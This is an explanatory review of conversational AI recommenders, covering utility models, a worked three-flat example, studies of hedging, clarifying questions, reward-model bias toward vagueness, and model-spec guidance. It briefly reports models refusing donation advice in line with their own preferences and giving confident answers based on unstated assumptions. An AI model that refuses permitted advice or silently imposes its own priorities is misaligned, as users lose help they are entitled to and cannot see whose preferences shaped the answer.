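# Vague Recommendations, Model Defaults and Explicit Preference Models in Conversational AI

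## What a recommender needs to know about a person

A recommender system is software that selects the few options that should suit a person from more than they could look through. Online shops, film services and property sites have long used such systems. People now ask chatbots many of the same questions, such as which laptop to buy, which part of town to live in or which charity to support. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT in 2026, along with writing and looking things up. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a figure from the National Retail Federation, a trade body, that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. A chatbot used this way is a conversational recommender, a system that learns what a person wants and suggests options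 through dialogue.

### From past behaviour to conversation

The best-known recommenders work from past behaviour. Collaborative filtering uses a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, where a few cells hold a rating, a click or a purchase and most are empty. It fills in the empty cells by finding people whose rows resemble the current user's. In a common version, matrix factorisation, the system gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, fitted so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results comes close to the known ratings. These numbers capture taste to some extent, but they have no names, and a user could neither read nor correct them. Content-based filtering uses the features of the items instead. Someone who liked three Nordic crime novels gets a fourth, regardless of what other readers thought of it.

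Both methods need a record of the user's past behaviour. Korikov and Sanner (2024), in *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation*, credit conventional systems with predicting behaviour well across millions of users and items, but say their main limit is how little a click or a purchase conveys. Past behaviour can also miss what a person now aspires to. A new user has no record at all, which is known as the cold-start problem. This problem largely persists for flats and cars, because people choose them so rarely. Designers of recommenders for such goods therefore turned to asking users what they want. The user states requirements, such as a maximum price, the system removes whatever fails them, and the user critiques what is left ("like this one, but cheaper").

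Before large language models, the dialogue versions of these systems mostly filled in forms. As Korikov and Sanner describe it, the system updated a set of slots at each turn, such as preferred cuisine, each of which took a value from a fixed list. It then composed a reply from the slots, often with a template. This was rigid, because a diner who wanted a place where their father would not feel out of place had no slot for that. But anyone could see what the system had recorded about the user by looking at the form.

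Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large bodies of text to produce text in reply, made the form unnecessary. In the simplest design, the conversation is the only record. The user can say anything, and the model has general knowledge about the options. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf LLMs can beat earlier conversational recommenders that developers had trained for the task. In the early experiments that Korikov and Sanner review, LLMs without special training generally did worse than collaborative filtering when there was plenty of behavioural data, but were competitive when there was little data on the user. Those models are several generations old, and the gap may have changed since. A bare chat history still has no marker that separates a priority from a passing remark. Some newer designs bring back a form, with fixed headings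 under which the LLM writes free text.

### Options, situation, priorities

To recommend a flat, a system needs facts about the options, such as the rent, the journey to work and the street noise. It also needs facts about the user's situation, such as where they work, what they earn and whether they have a dog. Finally, it needs the user's priorities, meaning how much each attribute counts when attributes conflict. An attribute is any feature that differs between the options and may matter to the user.

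Neither the user nor the recommender starts with all the information needed for a good recommendation. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan model a conversation in which the LLM has information about the whole range of options and how tastes vary across the population, while the user has only their own tastes. A traveller planning a holiday, for example, has some idea of what she enjoys but little idea of what the city offers. *When to Ask a Question* describes generative models as perpetually in a cold start, since each new request may concern something on which the model has no information about this user. The model could ask, but answering takes effort, which may not be worth it for a weak preference. So the user leaves things out and the model fills them in, much as an image generator given "a robot relaxing under a tree" has to produce some particular kind of tree.

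In ordinary talk, people mix their situation with their priorities. Korikov and Sanner reproduce a classification of what people tell a restaurant recommender that separates the two. It counts "I am looking for a restaurant for my Valentine's day dinner" as context and wanting a place with a very good view as a preference. One can only guess from the occasion that the diner would pay more than usual for atmosphere.

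*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) makes finer distinctions in order to locate the step at which advice went wrong. It separates the facts in the request from the beliefs the model adds to them, and hard constraints from soft preferences. If a car buyer mentions harsh winters, that is a reason to ask about driving in snow, but it does not make all-wheel drive a requirement. A parent who needs six seats for at most $20,000 has set two hard constraints that anyone can check against a specification. The same parent's wish for low running costs is a soft preference, and only the parent can say how much extra purchase price it justifies. The paper also gives the example of a request for a "large and cheap" car, for which one adviser recommends a roomy, more expensive model and another a smaller, cheaper one. Both cars meet the hard constraints, and the advisers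 need not have made an error, because the request didn't specify how to weigh space against price.

A constraint removes options, and a priority orders the ones that remain. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) builds this distinction into everyday choices for an experiment on clarifying questions. Each of its six scenarios has three smaller decisions, and each decision pairs a hard constraint with a preference that the brief leaves open. For example, the buyer of a smart lock must have it installed within a week but may prefer to fit it themselves or have someone else do it, and the available products allow either. In the apartment scenario, set in Chicago, the conditions cover viewing times, rent including compulsory utility costs, the deposit and the journey home after a late shift, and an assistant could meet them all and still have a choice to make.

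A person's stated priority can substantially change what a recommender suggests, even when the options stay the same. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) gave three commercial models the requirements of 150 invented New York renters, each with a pool of 120 real listings, so the models had the facts about every option. The models broke a stated hard constraint in 1.8% of recommendations, compared with 66.6% for random picks. When Lo kept the listings the same and changed only the sentence about what mattered most to the renter, the median recommended rent moved by $646 a month and the median commute by 12.3 minutes, in the direction the renter had asked for. If a renter leaves that sentence out, the models will still recommend listings, but something other than the renter's stated wishes will determine where in that range the rents fall.

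A recommender can make some comparisons without knowing a person's priorities. Lo counts a listing as strictly dominated if another in the same pool is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms, so choosing between the two on those attributes involves no trade-off. Yet 39.0% of the models' recommendations were strictly dominated. The share ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% as Lo varied the number of suitable listings in the pool, but it shows that a system can have the right information and still rank badly. Most hard choices are between listings that don't dominate each other, such as a cheap flat that is noisy and a quiet one that is far out, and somebody has to say how much quiet matters.

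### Attributes, weights and a utility function

A utility function makes that judgement explicit. It is a rule that gives each option a number so that better options, by a person's own lights, score higher. The usual starting point is the additive form:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

Here x is an option and i runs over the attributes. The term vᵢ(x) rates option x on attribute i from 0 to 1, where 1 is always best, so a cheap flat rates high on "low rent". The weight wᵢ measures how much attribute i counts. Making the weights add up to 1 keeps U between 0 and 1 as well. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, describes recommenders that use this kind of sum and let each user supply a weight for each attribute. If a user doesn't have these weights ready, the system has to obtain them through preference elicitation, which means asking questions or offering choices.

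Ratings and weights rest on different evidence. The ratings come mostly from facts about the flats, although someone has to decide which rent counts as 0 and which as 1. The weights describe how much each feature matters to the person, so two people can agree on every rating and still choose different flats without either having misunderstood anything.

When a recommender adds the terms up, a high value on one attribute can make up for a low value on another, as *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) notes of its own additive formula. A flat beside a motorway can rank first if it is cheap enough. That is the wrong answer for someone who cannot sleep through traffic, so for them quiet should be a hard constraint that low rent cannot offset.

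The additive form also lets a recommender ignore any attribute on which two options are equal when comparing them, a property that *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls separability. If every flat on the list has one bedroom, the weight on bedrooms cannot affect the ranking, so there is no point in asking about it. But the additive form assumes that the value of one attribute does not depend on the level of another, which may not hold for real preferences. For example, someone who would work from home in a quiet flat but go to the office every day from a noisy one cares more about the commute if the flat is noisy.

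### Three flats

Suppose a person has narrowed a search to three flats, all affordable and available, and asks a chatbot which one to take. The ratings are as follows.

| Flat | Low rent | Short commute | Quiet | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.567 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A is the cheapest, B the closest to work and C the quietest. No flat strictly dominates another, so the ratings alone do not eliminate any. With a weight of one third on each attribute, A scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.567. B has the same score because its ratings are 0.5 lower than A's for rent and 0.1 lower for quiet, but 0.6 higher for commute. C scores less than 0.02 below them.

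Choosing equal weights still sets priorities, because it treats a step of 0.1 on rent as worth exactly as much as a step of 0.1 on commute or quiet. Few people would volunteer that view. A small change in the weights also breaks the tie. If one attribute gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each, A wins with 0.60 when the larger weight is on rent, B wins with 0.60 when it is on commute, and C wins with 0.59 when it is on quiet.

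So "it depends" is a fair report of what the chatbot has to go on. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for when it is fair and applies it to choosing an apartment, among other cases. The test is to find the best options under each set of preferences that fits what the user has said so far. If some option is among the best under all of them, the system should recommend it, however much remains unknown. If each set has a best option but no option is common to all, the system should ask about the user's preferences. If nothing meets the constraints, such questions will not help, and the system should propose relaxing a constraint. The person with three flats has said nothing about priorities, so every weighting is still possible, no flat is best under all of them, and the system should ask.

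An answer that stops at "it depends" is still vague, because it gives neither a recommendation nor the conditions for choosing each option. Without learning anything more, the chatbot could have recommended A if low rent clearly matters most, B if the commute does, and C if quiet does.

### Two claims

The flats are a small test case for two claims about conversational recommenders. The first is that open dialogue tends to end in vague answers. The request about the flats is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts or priorities on which the best answer depends. A reply that lists considerations is at least partly right for everyone who might have sent that request. Covering many possible users in this way, by listing options or conditions without choosing, is called hedging. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) gives the example of a user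 who asks whether an outfit suits an event and gets a list of factors such as dress code, fabric and colours. The claim would be much weaker if chatbots reliably asked for the missing information and then chose, and Zheng and colleagues note that current assistants increasingly do ask.

The other claim concerns the opposite case, in which the chatbot simply says "take A" without being given the user's priorities. It holds that this answer reflects the model's own priorities. The argument is that A is the best choice only under some weightings, and since the user supplied none, the weighting must have come from the model. But there are at least two other explanations. The model may have picked A without any weighting, for instance because A came first. When Hallak and colleagues had a small model, Llama-8B, compare two cars in both orders, it chose whichever car came first both times in 94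 of 367 trials. Or the model may have guessed what most renters want, as in the account Park and colleagues give, in which case the priorities are those it attributes to most renters rather than its own.

"Default preferences" is a neutral term for the pattern of choices a model makes when the user has stated no priorities, and it implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. There is some evidence that models have measurable preferences and that these can show up in advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), all five models tested showed patterns of refusal that corresponded to their preferences when users wanted advice on donations. But refusing to advise on a charity is different from choosing a flat, so the claim still needs evidence that a model's defaults are stable enough to act as weights and that they decide the answer, rather than list order or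 a guess about the average renter.

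## Why chatbots answer open requests vaguely

An answer is vague if it neither makes a choice nor explains what the choice depends on, however much detail it contains. A reply to the person choosing between three flats could give the exact rent and journey time for each without helping them decide. Some replies that name no flat are still useful, though, so not every answer that doesn't pick one is vague.

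### Possible replies about the three flats

| Reply to "which flat should I take?" | Kind of reply | What the renter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Think about your budget, your commute and how you feel about noise. | Vague | Attributes they already knew about |
| A if low rent matters most, B if the commute does, C if quiet does. | Conditional | A flat, if they know their own priority |
| Which matters most to you: rent, commute or quiet? | Clarifying question | A flat in the next turn |
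| I don't know how noisy C is at night, and that could rule it out, so visit before deciding. | Honest uncertainty | Something to check |
| How much quiet is worth is up to you, and I take no side on it. | Neutral | No flat yet, though one could still follow |
| I can't choose a home for you. | Refusal | A reason to ask elsewhere |
| Take A. | Direct | A flat, based on priorities they never stated |

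A chatbot that is honest about its uncertainty names a specific fact that it doesn't know and that could change the choice, instead of just saying "it depends." In the table, that fact is the noise at night, which the renter can check.

Suppose one renter cares most about rent, another about the commute and a third about quiet. All three can use the same conditional answer to choose different flats, whereas a vague list of considerations doesn't help any of them choose. Conditional answers suit this case because there are only three flats and three attributes. With many more combinations they become too long to read, and asking the user a question takes less effort.

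A chatbot can stay neutral about what a person's priorities ought to be and still give specific advice. It can decline to say whether quiet is worth an extra £200 a month, yet work out which flat best fits the renter's own view, so neutrality doesn't justify a vague answer once the renter has stated that view. A refusal, unlike a vague answer, turns down the request itself, sometimes for reasons unrelated to missing information, as with the refusals of donation advice that correlated with models' preferences. An answer of just "Take A" is specific, but the renter cannot tell whether A suits them.

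### Choosing a reply without knowing the goal

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, by Christine Herlihy and three colleagues, examines how a chatbot chooses a type of reply when a request for a recommendation leaves out details. The chatbot can refuse, respond directly, hedge, clarify with up to three questions, or interrogate the user with more than three. These replies differ in how useful they are and how much reading and answering they require. If a user asks whether an outfit suits an event, clarifying means asking what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. Interrogating might add questions about the user's height and favourite colour.

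The hedge category covers more than vague replies. Herlihy and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort replies into these types, and they instructed it to count a reply as a hedge if it offered several options or the conditions under which each would hold. Both the conditional answer about the flats and the list of considerations would therefore count as hedges.

They model the conversation as a partially observed decision process. The user has a goal, θ, which the chatbot never sees directly. It sees the request, q, makes a reply, a₁, sees the user's answer, o₁, replies again with a₂, and so on. A function U scores the whole conversation against the goal. A policy is a rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, and the best policy, π*, has the highest expected score across the chatbot's users:

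π* = argmax E_users [ U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …) ]

Developers usually train chatbots with a different objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. In the same notation, this gives roughly:

π_RLHF ≈ argmax E_raters [ U(θ, q, a₁) ]

The lower formula counts only the first reply, so it gives a clarifying question no credit for the better answer it leads to. Suppose a third of renters put a weight of 0.8 on rent and 0.1 on each of the other attributes, a third favour the commute in the same way, and a third favour quiet. Telling everyone to take A scores an average of 0.567 in the first turn. Asking what matters most scores zero in that turn, so a rater who judges only the first turn would score it lower, but the chatbot can then send each renter to the right flat, for an average of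 0.81. The conditional answer also averages 0.81, in a single turn, if renters know their own priorities and read to the end.

The lower formula also averages over raters instead of users. A rater who reads someone else's request has to guess what that person wanted, and may have different tastes in replies. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters preferred longer, more detailed answers than end users did. The extra length of a hedge is little trouble for the rater, who doesn't have to use the answer to make a decision.

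Both causes are conjectures, because Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 as it was and did not train a comparison model on whole conversations. Their account also predicts two faults, confident guesses and long hedges, since a rater who judges one turn at a time could reward either just as easily.

### What GPT-4 did when requirements were missing

Herlihy and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate how often people leave important information out of their requests. It classed more than 23% of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as critically underspecified, meaning that they lacked at least one important factor and would be difficult to answer well without it. For example, one person wanted places to park near 72nd Street, and another said that a friend barely talked to them any more and they didn't know why.

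The 23% figure is rough. When the researchers tried the same classifier on artificial requests with a known number of missing requirements, it found only 14% of the critically underspecified ones, and only 1% of those about films. It may therefore have missed many real cases too. But the researchers labelled the artificial requests by counting requirements, and a person might think some of them could still get a good answer.

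The artificial requests were for films, gifts or house plants, and each started with four requirements. For a film, these were the genre, period of release, audience and running time. The researchers then deleted some of the requirements, and they called a request critically underspecified if at most one was left. GPT-4 hedged and asked questions more often as more information was missing, but at every level it responded directly far more often than it did either, for both the artificial and the real requests. This model in 2024 therefore failed less often by being vague than by answering as if the request were complete.

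For example, one OpenAssistant user wanted a prompt for a good-looking picture from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By default, GPT-4 treated the program's name as the subject of the image and wrote a prompt for a picture of particles spreading through a medium. When told to hedge, it offered prompts for a landscape, a portrait and an abstract image to suit different tastes. When told to clarify, it responded with questions about the type of image, the colours and the theme.

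The two failures overlap more than their labels suggest. In the film tests, GPT-4's direct replies to critically underspecified requests were the longest of all, because it added explanations or listed many films. A long list with no conditions counted as direct, even though it leaves the user to choose. The classifier also missed about a third of the replies that people had labelled as hedges. Both points suggest that the results understate how often GPT-4 avoided a choice, but they don't show by how much.

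Herlihy and colleagues then tested whether asking questions early improves recommendations. GPT-4 received a film request and either replied as usual, hedged or asked up to three questions. If it asked, a second LLM played the user and revealed a requirement only when a question covered it. The score was the share of the four requirements that a film met, averaged over all the films recommended. Asking scored nothing in the first turn, but the recommendations that followed were much better, especially for critically underspecified requests. Hedging scored lower than a direct reply, partly because of the scoring method. A hedge with one suitable film for each taste loses marks for every film meant for somebody else, even though a real user could skip those films.

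### Two remedies

Herlihy and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the LLM itself unchanged. One was a fixed instruction. Telling GPT-4 to ask itself whether it had enough information made little difference. It worked better to tell GPT-4 to ask about the most relevant missing factors if important ones were missing, and to respond directly otherwise. With this instruction, GPT-4 mostly asked questions when requests were critically underspecified, asked fewer when less was missing, and responded directly when nothing was. Its subsequent film recommendations met more of the user's requirements when requests were critically underspecified, and this advantage shrank as requests became more complete.

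The other remedy uses past conversations to choose the type of reply. The system labels each reply in a set of rated conversations by type, then estimates the eventual score that each type leads to from a given point in the conversation. For a new request, it finds the five most similar past requests, averages their scores for each type of reply, and instructs GPT-4 to use the type with the highest average. Because the score covers the whole conversation, a question's score also reflects the recommendation that follows it. This method beat default GPT-4 at every level of missing information and did slightly better than the fixed instruction. Herlihy and colleagues warn that this order could reverse if past conversations do not resemble future ones.

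Their simulated user answered every relevant question truthfully and never left. A small study offers some evidence that real users will put up with questions. *Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asks about needs before it proposes a plan. For "Plan a 5-day trip to Hawaii", the ordinary chatbot gave a generic itinerary straight away. The other asked questions such as "Hotel or Airbnb?", recorded the answers in an editable panel, and linked parts of the plan to the needs they served. Of 22 participants, 16 preferred the one that asked questions. The study can't show how much the questions contributed to this preference, since the panel and the rest of the design changed too.

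### What the reward favours

Human raters cannot score every reply during training, so developers commonly train a reward model on the raters' choices and use it to score replies instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour vague text more than people do. It defined a vague reply as one that makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. A specific reply about exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague reply mentions that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. A reply about the flats could be specific in this sense without choosing one.

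Bharadwaj and colleagues produced pairs of replies to 100 research questions, with the replies in each pair differing mainly in vagueness. They then compared the scores of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The scores conflicted with the majority view on more than half of the pairs, and on average they favoured the vague reply more often than people did. Commercial LLMs used as judges showed the same tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong, and that reward models then exaggerate this pattern.

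By contrast, the reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two replies used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A bulleted list of things to consider when choosing a flat could benefit because raters like the format and reward models score the content generously.

Training can at least partly correct the leaning towards vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues took replies that raters had rejected, made them vaguer, and trained the reward models to score them below the preferred replies. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, while their scores on a general test hardly changed. These findings concern reward models and research questions that usually have a specific right answer. The study did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward,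 so whether people would get clearer recommendations remains untested.

More specific rewards would also leave the single-turn problem in place, since a reward model can score a specific guess higher than a question. Judging a reply by the conversation it leads to would address this more directly. *CLAIM* (2026), on clarification by LLMs, cites a paper that takes this approach, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach Large Language Models to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Better training could make an early question more likely, but it would not necessarily keep answers accurate over several rounds.

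### How newer models reply

GPT-4 is several generations old, and more recent tests give mixed results. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

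Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect ambiguity but don't act on it, and they attribute this to training that rewards answers over admissions of doubt. Their evidence is weakened by a prompt that told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was just a tendency to say yes. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which were already old when the study came out in May 2026. Still, adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often, although the passages could not show what the user meant. A flat-hunting chatbot might likewise ask fewer questions when it has a full set of listings.

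*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of five models, found much more restraint. When factual questions were complete, 59.9% of replies were right and 38.5% were wrong. When important details were missing, 31.8% were right and 34.5% were wrong. The rest, about a third, were requests for clarification and refusals combined. Despite this restraint, the share of wrong answers fell by only four points. Among 469 cases in which a model answered both versions, 97 went from right to wrong when details were missing, and only 20 went from wrong to right.

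Models differ in how they ask questions when they work alone on long tasks. *LHAW* (2026) let AI agents question a simulated user and had an LLM judge the questions. In trials where the agent asked something, the judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% and the Gemini models for asking too little in 31%. The most common fault across models was poor wording, often several questions packed into one.

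None of these tests measured how often a current model gives a vague answer to a request like the one about the flats. The nearest evidence is a research note from Forethought, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which compared replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped for. In one scenario, an executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The note says the replies were too opinionated and too absorbed in the details, and should have asked about constraints or questioned the process. The fault it describes is premature commitment rather than hedging, though it covers four invented scenarios and calls its own conclusions very tentative.

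Developers have also tried to make answers less evasive. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant that should give clearer answers to requests for advice, with the most important information first. A March update cut unnecessary caveats, and one in May reduced overly long or bullet-heavy replies. The notes give no measurements. They also say GPT-5.4 delivers what the user wanted with "less back and forth". That is an improvement when the request is complete, but in the example of the three flats, the model might guess instead of asking a question.

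### Whether the chatbot should choose

A chatbot may answer vaguely because its developer wants the user to decide. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

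Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to recommendations, which warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. A chatbot that says "take A" because most renters want low rent seems to do this, unless it states that assumption. The passage still allows a specific answer, since a conditional one such as "take A if low rent matters most to you" tells the renter which flat to take and leaves the decision to them.

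Some of the guidance could encourage hedging. According to Mowshowitz, the new version tells the model to cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request, if possible, and to seek clarification as needed. Whether a model hedges or asks will depend on how training turns the guidance into examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

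Forethought's draft guidance describes the assistant as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", but also says it should give a recommendation when someone wants one and there is enough context. These are compatible if the user can reject the recommendation. A person who asks which flat to take has usually seen the considerations already and wants help weighing them. A recommendation with reasons gives them something to disagree with, while a list of considerations leaves them to do the weighing alone. The counterargument is that users should decide how much each consideration matters, and a confident recommendation may settle this before they have thought about it.

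The harder disagreement is over whether an assistant should bring in its own view of what is good. Forethought would let it do so openly. In one scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise, given that the senator cares about what can pass and what will be popular in her state. In the model reply, the assistant ranks the bills on those criteria, then separately notes that a pandemic preparedness bill does poorly on both but could matter enormously. In the scenario about computing power, the assistant leans towards giving more to the AI safety team, and discloses that this rests partly on the benefit to society as well as the company's near-term priorities. The executive can then discount the advice if they don't share that concern for society.

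OpenAI's passage also allows a model to raise things the user has overlooked, so it is closer to Forethought's draft than it first appears. Both positions are against hidden influence, but they differ in emphasis. Forethought's draft lets the assistant have its own view of what is good for the user and society, while OpenAI's passage ties the model's role to the user's own reflection.

Forethought's model replies don't always recommend one option, either. In one example, a restless product manager at a bank wants to know what else they could do. The AI describes four directions and asks what is behind the restlessness. A list was a reasonable start because the manager had asked for options. In another, the head of an AI company describes a dilemma over pausing development. The AI says it can't tell them the right answer, then suggests other options and a better way to decide.

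The draft doesn't say how much context is enough, which is hard to judge even with three flats. Suppose the renter says that quiet matters most. C is the best flat whenever quiet gets more than four sevenths of the total weight. But with weights of 0.50 on quiet, 0.45 on rent and 0.05 on the commute, A beats C by 0.67 to 0.63. "C if quiet matters most" is clear and specific, but it is the wrong recommendation for that renter. To avoid the mistake, the chatbot would have needed to ask how close rent came to quiet in importance.

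## Why more conversation may not sharpen the answer

More questions will help a renter only if the chatbot asks how close rent comes to quiet in importance, the renter can answer, and the answer affects which flat the chatbot recommends. The remedy depends on which of these fails. A renter who can't describe the trade-off may still be able to choose between two flats, while a chatbot that asks about the wrong things needs better questions. If it asks good questions but doesn't use the answers, asking more will lengthen the conversation without improving the recommendation.

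### Describing priorities or showing them

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey more to an AI by writing instructions or by letting it see their choices. The 267 subjects, adults in the US, first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Each lottery was a set of possible payments with a probability for each, and many of the pairs offered a choice between a safer payment and a larger but less certain one. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and they could look at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new, similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions.

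For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and matched 74% of the subject's later ones. The other received the written instructions and matched 71%. An agent given no information about the subject matched 65%, presumably because many people make the same choices. The earlier choices added nine percentage points to that baseline, and the instructions added six.

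Two past choices between closely matched lotteries were enough to equal the written instructions, but two from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, brought the match to only 68%. The same applies to flats. If the renter prefers A to a flat that is worse in every way, that choice gives no information about the renter's priorities. But if the renter prefers A to C and the additive formula holds, 0.6 times the weight on rent must exceed 0.45 times the weight on quiet plus 0.1 times the weight on the commute. Rent must therefore count for more than three quarters as much as quiet, which could not be inferred from the renter's statement that quiet matters most.

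The instructions did worse mainly because of how people wrote them. Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each subject's 13 choices, with the same information and directions as the subject. An agent using these matched 73% of later choices, significantly more than with the subjects' own instructions and about as many as with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the subjects' versions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. Written instructions can evidently convey the information in the choices, but the subjects had trouble writing ones that did. Some may not have tried very hard, since the gap between the two agents was smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

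Individual results varied widely around these averages. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the clearest advantage for people who often departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain payment to a probable larger one, but switch to the larger payment when both probabilities shrink in proportion. Each such departure, out of a possible four, was associated with a match 4.1 points lower for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Among people with no departures, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to describe, and that choices reflect them without any description.

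Subjects were poor judges of which method suited them. Each had to decide whether to give the agent their choices or their instructions, and 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better option, which is not statistically better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. A chatbot therefore can't safely choose between the methods by asking users whether they would rather explain or choose.

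When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar. But the GPT-5.4 agent matched only 71% of subjects' later choices when it used instructions written by GPT-5.4, no better than with the subjects' own. With Claude's instructions, it matched 74%. When a subject's instructions pointed to one lottery and their past choices to another, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. The choice of model therefore affected how much a person's words counted against their behaviour, which is itself a judgement about that person.

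These results do not show that an explicit preference model works better than a chatbot, because a language model interpreted both the choices and the instructions from a prompt. Ellis and Huang did fit a utility function to the same 13 choices as a benchmark. It described each subject by how much they disliked risk, with an allowance for random error, and matched 75% of later choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74%. This simple formula was therefore no more accurate for lotteries than a leading language model, but anyone can inspect the number it uses. Flats might need more evidence than lotteries, since the formula would have to estimate how several attributes compare instead of a single attitude to risk.

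### Questions that miss the point

Even people who can state a preference clearly may never be asked about it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user one to three preferences to mention only if a question called for it. Four small models could ask up to ten questions and proposed a new answer after each one. GPT-4o played the users and judged whether an answer met all their preferences.

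In one example, a user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then whether the user wanted somewhere formal or casual, and uncovered the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B also began with cuisine. When the user mentioned authentic Indian dishes, it asked about regions, dishes from one region, and festivals, and only reached dietary restrictions on its fifth question. Each question followed from the previous answer, but the conversation had narrowed before it covered a preference that would affect almost any recommendation. Similarly, if a renter mentions cycling, a flat-hunting chatbot could ask about bike storage and then cycle routes, but never about noise.

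Success rates in the benchmark ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on questions about medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping, which is closer to choosing a flat. These figures may also overstate the models' success, because a conversation ended as soon as one answer met every preference. The benchmark therefore missed any case where a model would have asked more questions and then made its answer worse.

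Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested a more active user role in a task where the model had to summarise a document to the user's taste. The model showed a draft with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patents and from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles. Some gains were smaller, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise from 67% to 80% on Wikipedia. The models could mostly satisfy a preference once they knew it, so the main obstacle in this task was learning what it was. For the renter, this suggests that a provisional "A, unless noise bothers you" might reveal more than another open question. However, Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users will often participate so actively.

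*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) studied a related skill, adapting an explanation to the person who asked for it. One simulated user might want reassurance and little jargon, while another wants precise terminology. Each preference had a weight, and an explanation's score was a weighted sum, much like the utility of a flat. The paper compared three answers from each model: a generic one, one written after asking the user up to five questions, and one written with access to the user's full list of preferences.

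In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the answer a model gave after asking the user questions suited the user less well than its generic answer. In the best case, asking questions closed about 40% of the gap between the generic answer and the fully informed one. Li and colleagues suggest that models often changed things that were already acceptable.

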